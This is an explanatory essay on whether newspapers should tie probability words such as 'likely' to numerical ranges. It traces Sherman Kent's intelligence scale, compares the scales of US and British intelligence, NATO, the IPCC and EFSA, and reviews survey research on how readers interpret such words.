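# Should newspapers give words like "likely" a fixed numerical meaning?

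## What is a verbal probability scale, and where did the idea come from?

News reports often contain sentences such as "The central bank is likely to cut interest rates in March." The reader learns little more than that a cut is more probable than not. The journalist may have meant a 55% chance or a 90% chance, and somebody about to take out a mortgage might act differently on the two.

A probability word is a word or phrase that expresses how probable something is, such as "likely", "almost certain" or "a realistic possibility". Intelligence writers call these "words of estimative probability". A verbal probability scale is a published list that gives each such word a numerical range, called its band. If a newspaper announced that it would write "likely" only for chances between 55% and 80%, that range would be the band for "likely". Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and drug regulators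 publish such scales. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) call them lexicons, and note that they vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few.

A numerical band makes predictions checkable, but only when there are many of them. If a journalist writes that a rate cut is "likely" and it never comes, the journalist was not necessarily wrong, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. A hundred such predictions begin to show whether the journalist is well calibrated, which means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Calibration can't be measured for "likely" without a band, because nobody knows which frequency to compare the record with.

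Probability is also distinct from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with no polls and only two contradictory rumours may also give a little-known president a 50% chance of re-election, but with very little confidence. For some years, American intelligence estimates have included a text box that separates the two, using words like "probably" for the likelihood of an event and "high", "moderate" or "low" for confidence in the judgement. Marchio (2014) reproduces the box in *If the Weatherman Can*.

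In practice, people mix up probability and confidence. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites earlier research in which American analysts used probability words to show how confident they were in their conclusions. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU), agencies then used the term "confidence" inconsistently. A reporter who writes "likely" because the source is good makes the same mistake.

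### The Yugoslav estimate

The intelligence scales come from the work of Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined the CIA's Office of National Estimates in 1950 and directed it from 1952 to 1967. The office drafted National Intelligence Estimates, papers in which the CIA, the armed services and the State Department gave senior officials an agreed view of what other countries were likely to do.

On 20 March 1951 the office issued an estimate of the chance of an invasion of Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Stalin. The drafters could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but they saw military and propaganda preparations in the Soviet satellite states and concluded that an attack in 1951 was "a serious possibility". They expected satellite troops to do the fighting, with "unofficial" Soviet help. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a declassified briefing paper, quotes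 the passage at length.

A few days later, according to Kent (1964) in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who with his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

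Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, thought this second discovery was worse than having misled a reader, because it meant, Kent wrote, that the members had failed to communicate with each other. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and the Board may have spent five months agreeing only on wording. A follow-up estimate on 4 May noted further military preparations and repeated, with added emphasis, that an attack was "a serious possibility".

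No attack came in 1951, but that does not show whose estimate was better, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

The story is weak evidence. It is one man's recollection, published thirteen years later, of a board that had started with eight members. Kent's two accounts also differ slightly. In his memoir, quoted in *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of his office, he has everybody write the odds down, while in the essay he asks around. The spread is the same in both versions.

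### Kent's table

Kent and Foster decided that the word "possible" was part of the problem. Any horse in a race could possibly win, however poor its chances, so the word gives no indication of the odds. They wanted to reserve it for important things that were neither certain nor impossible, and whose chances nobody could estimate. They therefore thought writers should never modify it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" suggests an estimate of the odds.

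They drew up a table for everything whose chances an analyst could estimate. They first chose eleven phrases that seemed to express eleven degrees of probability, then attached numbers to them, and saw at once that this was a mistake. The distinctions were finer than the evidence could ever justify, and readers would not have picked them up from the words anyway. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and used five steps, with certainty (100%) and impossibility (0%) marking the two ends.

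| Kent's phrase | Central value | Margin, "give or take" | Resulting band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

"Likely" counted as a synonym of "probable", so its band was 63–87%. Read strictly, the table leaves gaps between some bands, and a 15% chance falls between the two lowest. Kent's explanatory note also differs slightly from the table. He says there that "unlikely" means a chance of about one in four, but it was an accepted synonym of "probably not", which the table puts at 30%. The margins are wide enough that neither problem does much harm, but a newsroom that copied the table would still have to decide what to call a 15% chance.

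### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that "poets" was meant to be somewhat disapproving. Their case was better than the name suggests. The poets held that writing about human affairs can convey only a general sense of a situation, and that fixing the meaning of "probable" gives language a bogus precision. They also thought the loose phrases were useful. For example, an analyst might write that Khrushchev "may well" have had some plan in the back of his mind, because the evidence doesn't support "probably" and "may" alone would lose a shade of meaning. Kent replied that this shade of meaning is about odds and that hinting at odds without stating them is fudging, and the poets challenged him to write something without fudging.

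Davis (2002), in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, reports that R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief deputies, complained that all the 2-to-1 chances and 50-50 odds in recent papers were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet, with an expletive before "poet".

Kent had no answer to one objection. There are probably as many "poets", his term for people who resist giving such words precise meanings, among readers as among writers, and those readers will miss a precise meaning however hard the writer works at it. Kent conceded this but wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." This seems to me the most important objection for newspapers, because an editor can instruct staff but not subscribers.

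 An editor can tell reporters what "likely" is to mean, and has no such hold over the people who buy the paper.

Kent himself noted another difficulty in a footnote. If there is a 30% chance of something grave, the table's wording is "probably not" or "improbable", which will probably reassure readers more than a 30% chance warrants. His remedy was to use a few more words in the sentence.

The mathematicians also disagreed with each other, because some of them already had their own scales, so the same word could mean different things in different reports. For the specialists who interpreted reconnaissance photographs, "possible" meant roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" meant his "almost certain". Military attachés graded the content of their reports by number, with "possibly true" in the middle of the range, though Kent thought the word "possibly" did not belong there.

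Dhami reports a 2015 study in which Canadian analysts were still reluctant to use numbers. They found the figures hard to calculate, feared giving a false sense of precision, and worried that others would use the figures to grade their performance. Kent had suspected something like that last motive in 1964, when he wrote that analysts reach for expressions that free them of responsibility for a judgement. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes the same reluctance among climate scientists and even some weather forecasters.

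### Why the table did not catch on

Kent had charts of the table made and showed them to colleagues. Some liked it enough to paste it on their office walls, and a few wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others ignored it, many laughed at it, and some attacked it with the poets' arguments. Foster, his one solid ally, soon left. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and instead pestered his associates one at a time, which he called a guerrilla strategy.

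By 1964 Kent thought a printed glossary was impractical. Writers were using so many accepted synonyms ("we believe" and "we estimate" both stood for "probable") that a full chart would no longer fit on the cover. He also thought the rules couldn't be enforced at the top, because nobody would tell the director of the CIA that his handwritten revision broke them.

Heard (2019), in a review of the book *War and Chance*, calls Kent's essay "something of an admission of defeat" and says the "poets", who resisted giving such words numerical meanings, prevailed for the rest of the century, apart from occasional experiments. Marchio describes the main exception, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon. Under General Daniel Graham, who had once worked for Kent, the agency printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates, and its analysts kept to the vocabulary. In January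 1976 it also began a trial of percentages in selected reports, then asked 750 readers for their opinion. Only 128 replied. A majority of them favoured the numbers, but they may not have been representative of the other 622.

The agency kept using percentages until at least August 1977. Marchio found no definitive account of why it stopped, but lists the departure of the officials who had pushed for numbers as one of the main reasons. There was also little demand for numbers. A 1977 study that drew on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little concern about words like "probably", even though people admitted that the words meant different things to different people. Official scales have since become routine in American intelligence, but a former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls writing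 and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the official scale.

### What Wark found

Kent's story concerns one phrase and a handful of colleagues. A larger study, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, appeared in the same 1964 issue of the CIA's journal. Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts what chance out of 100 each of 41 expressions conveyed, and sent a simpler questionnaire to policy staffs, from whom 63 officers replied. An expression passed if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

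"Likely" passed, since the analysts' most common answer was 70% and 83% of them came within 10 points of it. "Probably" did better still. "Possibly" failed, and so did "serious possibility", on which only 49% of the analysts came close to the most common answer. Kent's anecdote was therefore about one of the least reliable phrases in the trade, and it makes the ordinary words look less reliable than they were. However, Wark's respondents read or wrote such papers for a living, and even among them the policy officers generally took the words to mean lower probabilities than the analysts did.

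Newspapers print the same words for readers with no such training. The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), the May follow-up on Yugoslavia, lists thirteen government offices for distribution. Kent learned of his readers' misunderstanding because one of them knew him and asked. A newspaper may have millions of readers, few of whom will ever speak to the reporter, and they have no table to consult. Would they understand "likely" any better if the paper gave them one?

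## How do the scales in use today work, and how do they differ?

Several official bodies already publish tables that a newspaper could use. These bodies use mostly the same words but assign them different numbers.

American intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Later amendments did not change its probability words. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", whose current bands are in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO's five-word table comes from a 2016 draft of its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*. The 2021 and 2022 editions are restricted, so NATO staff may use different bands today.

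The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, set out its scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)* (Lee, Calvin and colleagues, 2023) still used the same bands. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, adapted the IPCC's scale in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty.

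| | United States | Britain | NATO (2016) | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: 95% to under 100% | – | virtually certain: 99–100%; extremely likely: 95–100% | almost certain: 99–100%; extremely likely: 95–99% |
| High | very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: 80–90% | highly likely: over 90% | very likely: 90–100% | very likely: 90–95% |
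| Above even | likely / probable: 55–80% | likely / probable: 55–75% | likely: 60–90% | likely: 66–100%; more likely than not: over 50% | likely: 66–90% |
| Around even | roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | even chance: 40–60% | about as likely as not: 33–66% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Below even | unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: 25–35% | unlikely: 10–40% | unlikely: 0–33% | unlikely: 10–33% |
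| Low | very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: 10–20% | highly unlikely: under 10% | very unlikely: 0–10% | very unlikely: 5–10% |
| Bottom | almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | remote chance: above 0% to 5% | – | extremely unlikely: 0–5%; exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | extremely unlikely: 1–5%; almost impossible: 0–1% |

The boundaries are less exact than they look here. The UK government puts an "approximately" sign before nearly every figure, and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the IPCC's boundaries as "fuzzy".

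### Three events on five scales

Suppose a newspaper has good estimates for three events next month. There is a 58% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates, a 78% chance that a rail strike will go ahead and an 85% chance that parliament will pass the budget. Writers who kept to each scale would use these words:

| Event | United States | Britain | NATO (2016) | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
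| Rate cut, 58% | likely | likely | even chance | about as likely as not, or more likely than not | about as likely as not |
| Strike, 78% | likely | no word (gap) | likely | likely | likely |
| Budget, 85% | very likely | highly likely | likely | likely | likely |

An American analyst would therefore call the rate cut "likely", while a NATO officer with the same estimate would call it an even chance. An IPCC author could call it "about as likely as not", which suggests even odds, or "more likely than not", which tells readers that a cut is more probable than no cut.

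Two scales can use different words for the same probability. If an American agency and a NATO headquarters both gave an event an 85% chance, the agency would write "very likely" and the headquarters would write "likely". A reporter who quoted both could easily describe a disagreement that did not exist.

Only chances between 66% and 75% count as "likely" on all five scales. That range includes 70%, the most common answer that Wark's intelligence analysts gave for the word in 1964. So a newspaper could use "likely" for chances of about 70% without contradicting any of these bodies. It would still need words for 60% and 80%, and for those it would have to follow some scales and contradict others.

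### Bands inside bands

The IPCC's bands are nested. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so anything "very likely" (at least 90%) is also "likely". The other four bodies use separate bands. EFSA kept most of the IPCC's words, but on its scale an event with a 95% chance is not "likely".

Nested bands suit people who can defend a minimum probability but not a maximum. A climate scientist may have good grounds for saying that the chance is at least two in three, but not for saying that it is below 90%. However, a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the chance is 70% or 97%. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a reader who knew this could infer that a "likely" finding had fallen short of "very likely", but few newspaper readers will have read their guidance.

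Nested bands also make a forecaster's errors harder to detect. If 97% of the events that a forecaster called "likely" happened, the record would fit the IPCC's definition, but on EFSA's scale the forecaster would have been much too cautious.

IPCC authors often apply the words to a range of values instead of to an event. Lee and colleagues put the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019 at 1.07°C, with a "likely range" of 0.8°C to 1.3°C, meaning there is at least a 66% chance that the true figure lies in that range. A journalist who writes that warming was "between 0.8 and 1.3 degrees" leaves out the chance, as high as one in three, that the true figure lies outside it.

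### The British gaps

Britain's yardstick has gaps between its bands. "Likely" stops at about 75% and "highly likely" starts at about 80%, so there is no word for the strike, at 78%. Defence Intelligence (2023), the branch of the Ministry of Defence that developed the yardstick, says the gaps are there "to avoid a false impression of accuracy".

In practice the gaps make little difference to an analyst who thinks in steps of five percentage points, because every multiple of five from 5% to 95% has a phrase except 50%. Such an analyst would round the strike up to 80% and call it "highly likely". But "a realistic possibility" ends just below 50% and "likely" begins at about 55%. A British analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even therefore has no official phrase for this, although it must be among the most common judgements people make.

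The British yardstick includes an odd phrase, "a realistic possibility", which officially means a chance of about 40% to just under 50%, or slightly less likely than not. The phrase breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", but the yardstick does give odds for it. A reporter who paraphrases it as "likely" wrongly puts the chance above 50%, and one who shortens it to "possible" omits the estimate.

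The American scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for a chance of one in a thousand. Its bands have no gaps between them, but neighboring bands share a boundary, so an event with a probability of exactly 80% can be called either "likely" or "very likely".

### Mirror images

Four of the five scales are symmetrical around 50%. On the American scale, for example, a bill that is "likely" to pass (55–80%) is "unlikely" to fail (20–45%), so a headline writer can write either version without knowing the number.

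On the British scale, the word for an event's chance of happening doesn't always determine the word for its chance of not happening, because there are four bands below 50% and only three above it. A bill that is "likely" to pass has a 25–45% chance of failing, which covers two bands. If the estimate is a 70% chance of passing, failure is "unlikely", but if it is 60%, failure is "a realistic possibility". The writer needs the estimate to choose between these terms, so a reader who sees only "likely" can't work out which one applies.

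Britain's extra term for chances just below 50% may still be defensible, because officials who read intelligence often want warning of bad events that will probably not happen, and the term lets analysts draw attention to these. It does not help with the case that worried Kent, a grave event with a 30% chance, because British analysts would still call that only "unlikely".

### How many words, and which ones?

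NATO's scale has five terms, as Kent's did, so its "likely" covers both 61% and 89%. The American and British scales have seven bands, and EFSA's has nine.

The longer scales add their extra terms in different parts of the range. EFSA has three terms above 90%, where NATO has one. This makes sense for food safety, because moving from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred, and a regulator may well have laboratory data good enough to tell the two apart. Intelligence analysts seldom have such data and get more use from distinctions in the middle. The American scale has three bands covering chances between 50% and 90%, while EFSA's has two. Political reporters are in much the same position as the analysts, but a science desk might prefer EFSA's scale.

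The designers of a scale must also decide how to treat synonyms, which helped to defeat Kent's glossary. ODNI allows two sets of terms, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable", and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them. If they do, the document must carry a disclaimer saying that the terms mean the same. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets the standards there, says analysts should use the yardstick and explain any other probability wording. Both rules leave writers little room to swap "likely" for "expected" to avoid repeating a word.

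Words such as "might" and "could" have no band on any of the five scales. Newspapers print sentences every day like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which the UK government gives as an example of a sentence that implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

### Iraq, Iran and the legend

Two intelligence failures revived Kent's idea in Washington. According to the NIU paper, Congress acted in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. That estimate used the language of confidence without explaining it, and its conclusions were badly wrong. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and in June 2007 ODNI turned this requirement into the first version of ICD 203.

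By 2007, National Intelligence Estimates included a legend for probability terms, in a box that also explained the difference between probability and confidence. Foreknowledge (2012), a compilation of material on the subject, quotes the one from that year's estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The legend defined "probably", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly" as a greater than even chance, and "unlikely" and "remote" as a less than even chance. A diagram showed the terms in order along a line, without percentages.

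The Iran estimate used a verbal scale without numerical bands, so a reader could tell that "very likely" was stronger than "likely", but not by how much. Under the legend's wording, 51% and 99% were both better than even. The directive of January 2015, which replaced the 2007 text, added the numbers. ODNI's reason, which Kent would have recognised, was that the customer should receive the message the analyst intended. ODNI added that clear meaning allows others to assess a judgement for accuracy, and that analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to lower the risk of being wrong.

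Britain started earlier, in the early 2000s, when Defence Intelligence developed its yardstick to help officials understand how likely an event was. The rest of the country's intelligence community now uses an updated form. Few people outside government had reason to know about it until February 2022, when Defence Intelligence posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter a week before Russian troops entered Ukraine, then began publishing regular assessments of the war. A year later, it published an explanation of why it kept writing "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". By then, journalists who quoted the updates were already passing on words with official probability ranges, whether or not they printed the ranges.

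The UK government still prefers the words to figures such as "55%". It argues that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so readers would read too much precision into a number. The poets made roughly the same case against Kent, but British analysts, unlike the poets, now have to fit their judgement into a numerical band before they choose the word.

### What happens to confidence

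Most of these bodies rate the evidence separately from the probability, and they do it in incompatible ways.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is likely." The analyst has to write that an attack is likely, and say in a separate sentence how good the evidence is. The Iran estimate shows what can go wrong when the two aren't clearly separated. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* picks out a judgement, made "with high confidence", that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The sentence gives no likelihood, so read literally, it expresses high confidence that a future event is certain.

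Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences is clearer for someone who reads the whole document, but it also makes it easy for a journalist to quote "likely" and leave out "low confidence", which may be the more important part.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Readers learn far more from an explanation such as "we have only one source, and he left the ministry in May" than from "low confidence" alone.

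NATO's doctrine has three confidence levels too, along with an older system for grading individual reports. A letter from A to F shows how reliable the source is, and a number from 1 to 6 shows how credible the information is. A "B2" report, for example, comes from a usually reliable source and is "probably true". A 3 means "possibly true", the same label that had annoyed Kent in the attachés' reports. NATO attaches no percentages to these grades, including "probably true", although the same doctrine defines "likely" in an assessment as 60–90%.

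The IPCC's system is the most elaborate. Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. From these they derive one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They use the likelihood scale only when they can also put a probability on the finding, and normally only when confidence is high or very high, which they then need not state. So "likely" without a stated confidence level implies good evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, because readers couldn't then distinguish an even chance from a lack of evidence.

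The rules are sensible but hard to follow. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its three sets of terms remain unclear. If climate scientists with written guidance have trouble distinguishing "high confidence" from "very likely", a newspaper should be wary of printing both.

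EFSA avoids the problem by having no separate confidence scale. Its experts are supposed to allow for weak evidence in the probability itself, for instance by giving a range that spans several bands. If they can't narrow the range at all, they report the question as inconclusive. Readers then have one judgement to understand instead of two, but they can't tell from a wide range alone what evidence is missing.

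### Rain and side effects

Many newspaper readers already see defined terms on the weather page. In forecasts from the American National Weather Service, a 20% probability of rain is a "slight chance", 30–50% is a "chance" and 60–70% is "likely". From 80% upwards, forecasters drop the qualifier and write "rain". If the three events in the example were showers, the 58% one would be rounded to 60% and called "rain likely", and the other two would be called "rain".

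The forecasters also define the event. The probability is the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at any given point in the area during the forecast period. Without that definition, someone who stayed dry while it poured across town couldn't tell whether the forecast was wrong. Some weather terms fix a time instead of a probability. In British gale warnings for shipping, "soon" means in six to twelve hours.

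European medicine regulators use a different kind of scale, which ties five words to the share of patients taking a drug who get a particular side effect. The right-hand column shows the British yardstick's term for the same chance in one patient.

| Side effect | Patients affected | British intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | "highly unlikely" or any stronger term |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | "remote chance" up to about 5%, then a gap |
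| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | "remote chance" |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | "remote chance" |
| Very rare | under 0.01% | "remote chance" |

A headache that affects 5% of patients is classed as a "common" side effect. A British analyst would describe a 5% chance as a "remote chance", and a NATO officer would call it "highly unlikely". On the US scale, 5% is the boundary between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely".

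A 5% chance can be called "common" in a drug leaflet and "very unlikely" in an analyst's forecast, and neither term is wrong. If a million people take the drug, 50,000 of them will get the headache, and a pharmacist will hear about it often. An analyst who gives a coup a 5% chance is thinking about one country, where it either happens or doesn't. But the patient who reads the leaflet is also a single case, so either term can describe that patient's risk.

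Each step on the medical scale is a factor of ten, because a regulator cares about the difference between one patient in 200 and one in 20,000. The intelligence scales don't distinguish between those risks, since the British one puts both under "remote chance" and the American one does not go below 1%. The medical scale is just as imprecise for high probabilities, where "very common" covers both 12% and 90%.

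Frequencies are also hard to put into words when no period is given. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any one year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once during a thirty-year mortgage, if the years are independent. On the British yardstick, it would be a "remote chance" for this year but "unlikely" for the life of the loan. A newspaper that adopted bands for "likely" and "unlikely" would also have to state the period. For drug risks, it would do better to print the number of patients affected.

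## What do readers think the words mean when nobody defines them?

In a 2004 study, Knapp, Raynor and Berry told patients that constipation was a "common" side effect. Regulators use "common" to mean that 1% to 10% of patients are affected, but these patients estimated on average that 34% of people would get constipation. Words like "likely" and "could" usually have no official meaning in a newspaper, so readers have to supply their own.

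### Phrases from a news website

Three Dutch researchers tested words that journalists use. They began with a list of 131 Dutch phrases, kept only those that had appeared at least 100 times on nu.nl, a popular news website, and then trimmed the list further to 29.

Between July and November 2018, 881 native speakers of Dutch completed the survey. Each phrase appeared in a sentence about something on which nobody would have strong expectations, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked." Participants moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show what probability the sentence conveyed. They saw the phrases one at a time, in random order, and could not change earlier answers.

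Their answers varied widely. Even without the lowest 5% and the highest 5%, they ranged from 41% to 86% for the Dutch word for "probable", from 11% to 55% for "sometimes" and from 70% to 96% for "almost always". So at least one participant in twenty thought a "probable" event was less likely than not to happen. The middle 90% of answers for "probable" spanned 45 points, compared with 25 for the American intelligence band of 55–80%.

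People agreed more on extreme words such as "certain" and "impossible", where the same range was about 20 points wide. But one participant in twenty put even "never" at 32% or higher.

Of the 881 participants, 226 were statisticians or carried out statistical analyses at least once a month. They agreed with each other no more than the other participants did, except perhaps slightly on extreme phrases such as "very likely". For every phrase, their average was within four points of the other participants'. Statistics courses don't teach people that "probable" means 70%, because statisticians have no such convention.

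The participants came from Twitter and the mailing lists of statistical societies, and 58% of the non-statisticians had a university education. A national newspaper's readers are more mixed, so they may well disagree more about what the words mean.

### Five thousand people take a quiz

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski used an online quiz to collect about 150,000 judgements in English from more than 5,000 people. The largest earlier open dataset covered just over a hundred people, as he explains in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. His data have been public since February 2026.

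In Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), each person first saw ten pairs of phrases and chose the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. The person then gave a number from 0% to 100% for each of 19 phrases, shown without a surrounding sentence. Before the analysis, Kucharski removed numbers extremely far from a phrase's average, because some people had probably misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

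The table compares some of the answers with the British yardstick. Most of the figures come from the BBC's *How likely is ‘likely’?* (2026), an episode of the radio programme *More or Less* in which Kucharski discussed the results.

| Phrase | What people took it to mean | British band |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | about 95% | 95% to under 100% |
| Likely; probable | roughly 50–100%, average just under 75% | 55–75% |
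| Realistic possibility | roughly 10% to near certainty, average just over 50% | 40% to under 50% |
| Highly unlikely | roughly 1–10% | 10–20% |
| Remote chance | roughly 1–10% | above 0% to 5% |

In *Lost in the Middle*, Ponce (2026) analysed answers from 5,174 participants. They agreed most on "about even", for which the middle half of answers were all exactly 50%. They disagreed most on "realistic possibility", for which the middle half ran from 25% to at least 75%. Kucharski points out that this phrase often appears in headlines. Readers who see it there have almost no way of guessing its official meaning.

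People largely agreed on what "highly unlikely" means, but they put it below the British band. A British analyst who calls a 15% chance "highly unlikely" is following the rules, but most readers will take the chance to be under 10%. NATO's band, under 10%, is much closer to ordinary usage. A newspaper that wanted its scale to need little explaining could choose the band for each phrase by comparing it with what readers already take the phrase to mean.

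In the paired comparisons, nobody thought that "almost no chance" conveyed a higher probability than "will happen", but people split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen". Kucharski also showed everybody one pair twice, at the start and end of the comparisons, with the order reversed. On close pairs such as "might" and "could", people often contradicted their earlier choice, and the BBC programme described their answers as somewhat arbitrary. Some people also chose one phrase as the more probable and then gave the other a higher number. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because individual readers have no firm meaning in mind for some of these words.

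More than half of the numbers people gave were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five. One person in five gave only round numbers. Readers who think in tens are unlikely to notice whether a band starts at 63% or 66%.

The participants chose to take part, and people who seek out a quiz about probability may be more comfortable with numbers than the average subscriber. TidyTuesday's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), which republished the data as an exercise for data analysts, also warns against using it to draw conclusions about causes. But the differences between groups were small. Americans' answers were about 1.03 times as high as British people's (72% rather than 70%, for example), and people with more degrees gave slightly lower answers. A sample with a different mix of ages and nationalities would probably shift the averages by a few points, but the wide spread for "realistic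 possibility" would remain.

Smaller tests had already suggested the same thing. *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018) describes one in which about two dozen NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, turned the words into numbers. They broadly agreed on some words and disagreed widely on others. The Mauboussins then surveyed a larger group of people from outside intelligence and science and got similar results.

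Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the research, concludes that people differ more in what they take words like "likely" to mean than most of them realize. This would explain why editors so rarely query the word. It seems clear to both the reporter and the editor, so neither has a reason to ask what number the other has in mind.

### How often such things happen anyway

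All these surveys tried to remove context by putting the words in bland sentences or showing them alone. News stories are full of context, and it changes what the words convey.

Readers' interpretations depend partly on the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. A "slight chance" of rain suggests a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because London is wetter. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) tested this effect in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*. In their first experiment, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical cases. In the second, students read pairs of forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was to begin with. A separate group had judged those probabilities beforehand.

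People attached higher numbers to neutral words such as "possible", and to words above neutral such as "usually", when the base rate was higher. The base rate had much less effect on words for low probabilities, such as "rarely". In the second experiment, people seemed to take some kind of average of the word's own meaning and the base rate.

Suppose a reader takes "likely" to mean 70% and averages that with the base rate. A newspaper reports that two strikes, in different industries, are "likely" to go ahead. If 80% of threatened strikes take place in the first industry and 20% in the second, the reader puts the chances at 75% and 45%. The experiments did not establish how much weight readers give the word and the base rate, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a reader could expect one strike and not the other even though the newspaper used the same word for both.

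If reporters tend to give too much weight to the latest rumour, it is sensible for readers to adjust their judgements towards what usually happens, the base rate. But if the reporter has already allowed for the base rate, the reader counts it twice. A newspaper could publish a scale explaining that "likely" is the reporter's final estimate, but this would help only if readers believed it.

Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* (Windschitl and Weber, 1999) describes an experiment in which people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some believed the destination was Calcutta and others Honolulu. The Calcutta group described the same risk in stronger words, such as "somewhat unlikely" where the Honolulu group tended towards "quite unlikely", and later remembered a higher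 number. Beliefs about how common malaria is in each place may not fully explain the difference. Other experiments in the series suggested that people also feel more certain of an event that fits their picture of the situation, however frequent they believe it to be.

### Warts, cancer and hurricanes

The seriousness of an event also affects what number people attach to a probability word. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton tried to separate this effect from that of the base rate. They asked people what number a doctor had in mind by a phrase such as "slight chance" when talking about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first people gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions. The obvious explanation is the base rate, because serious illnesses are usually rarer.

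The researchers then told people that the conditions were equally common. The numbers people gave now rose with seriousness, but fell again for life-threatening conditions. So seriousness had an effect of its own. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither seriousness nor the base rate explained.

For *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), Patt and Schrag gave 152 science students in Boston one of four surveys. Half played a television weather forecaster and chose a word for a 10% chance, either of a devastating hurricane or of early snow flurries. The other half played viewers, who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a range of probabilities.

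"Unlikely" was the forecasters' most common choice for both events, but more of them used "likely" or "medium likelihood" for the hurricane than for the flurries. Viewers heard the same words about both events, yet their most common estimate was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries. It seems that forecasters exaggerate the probability of a disaster, and that viewers expect this and correct for it.

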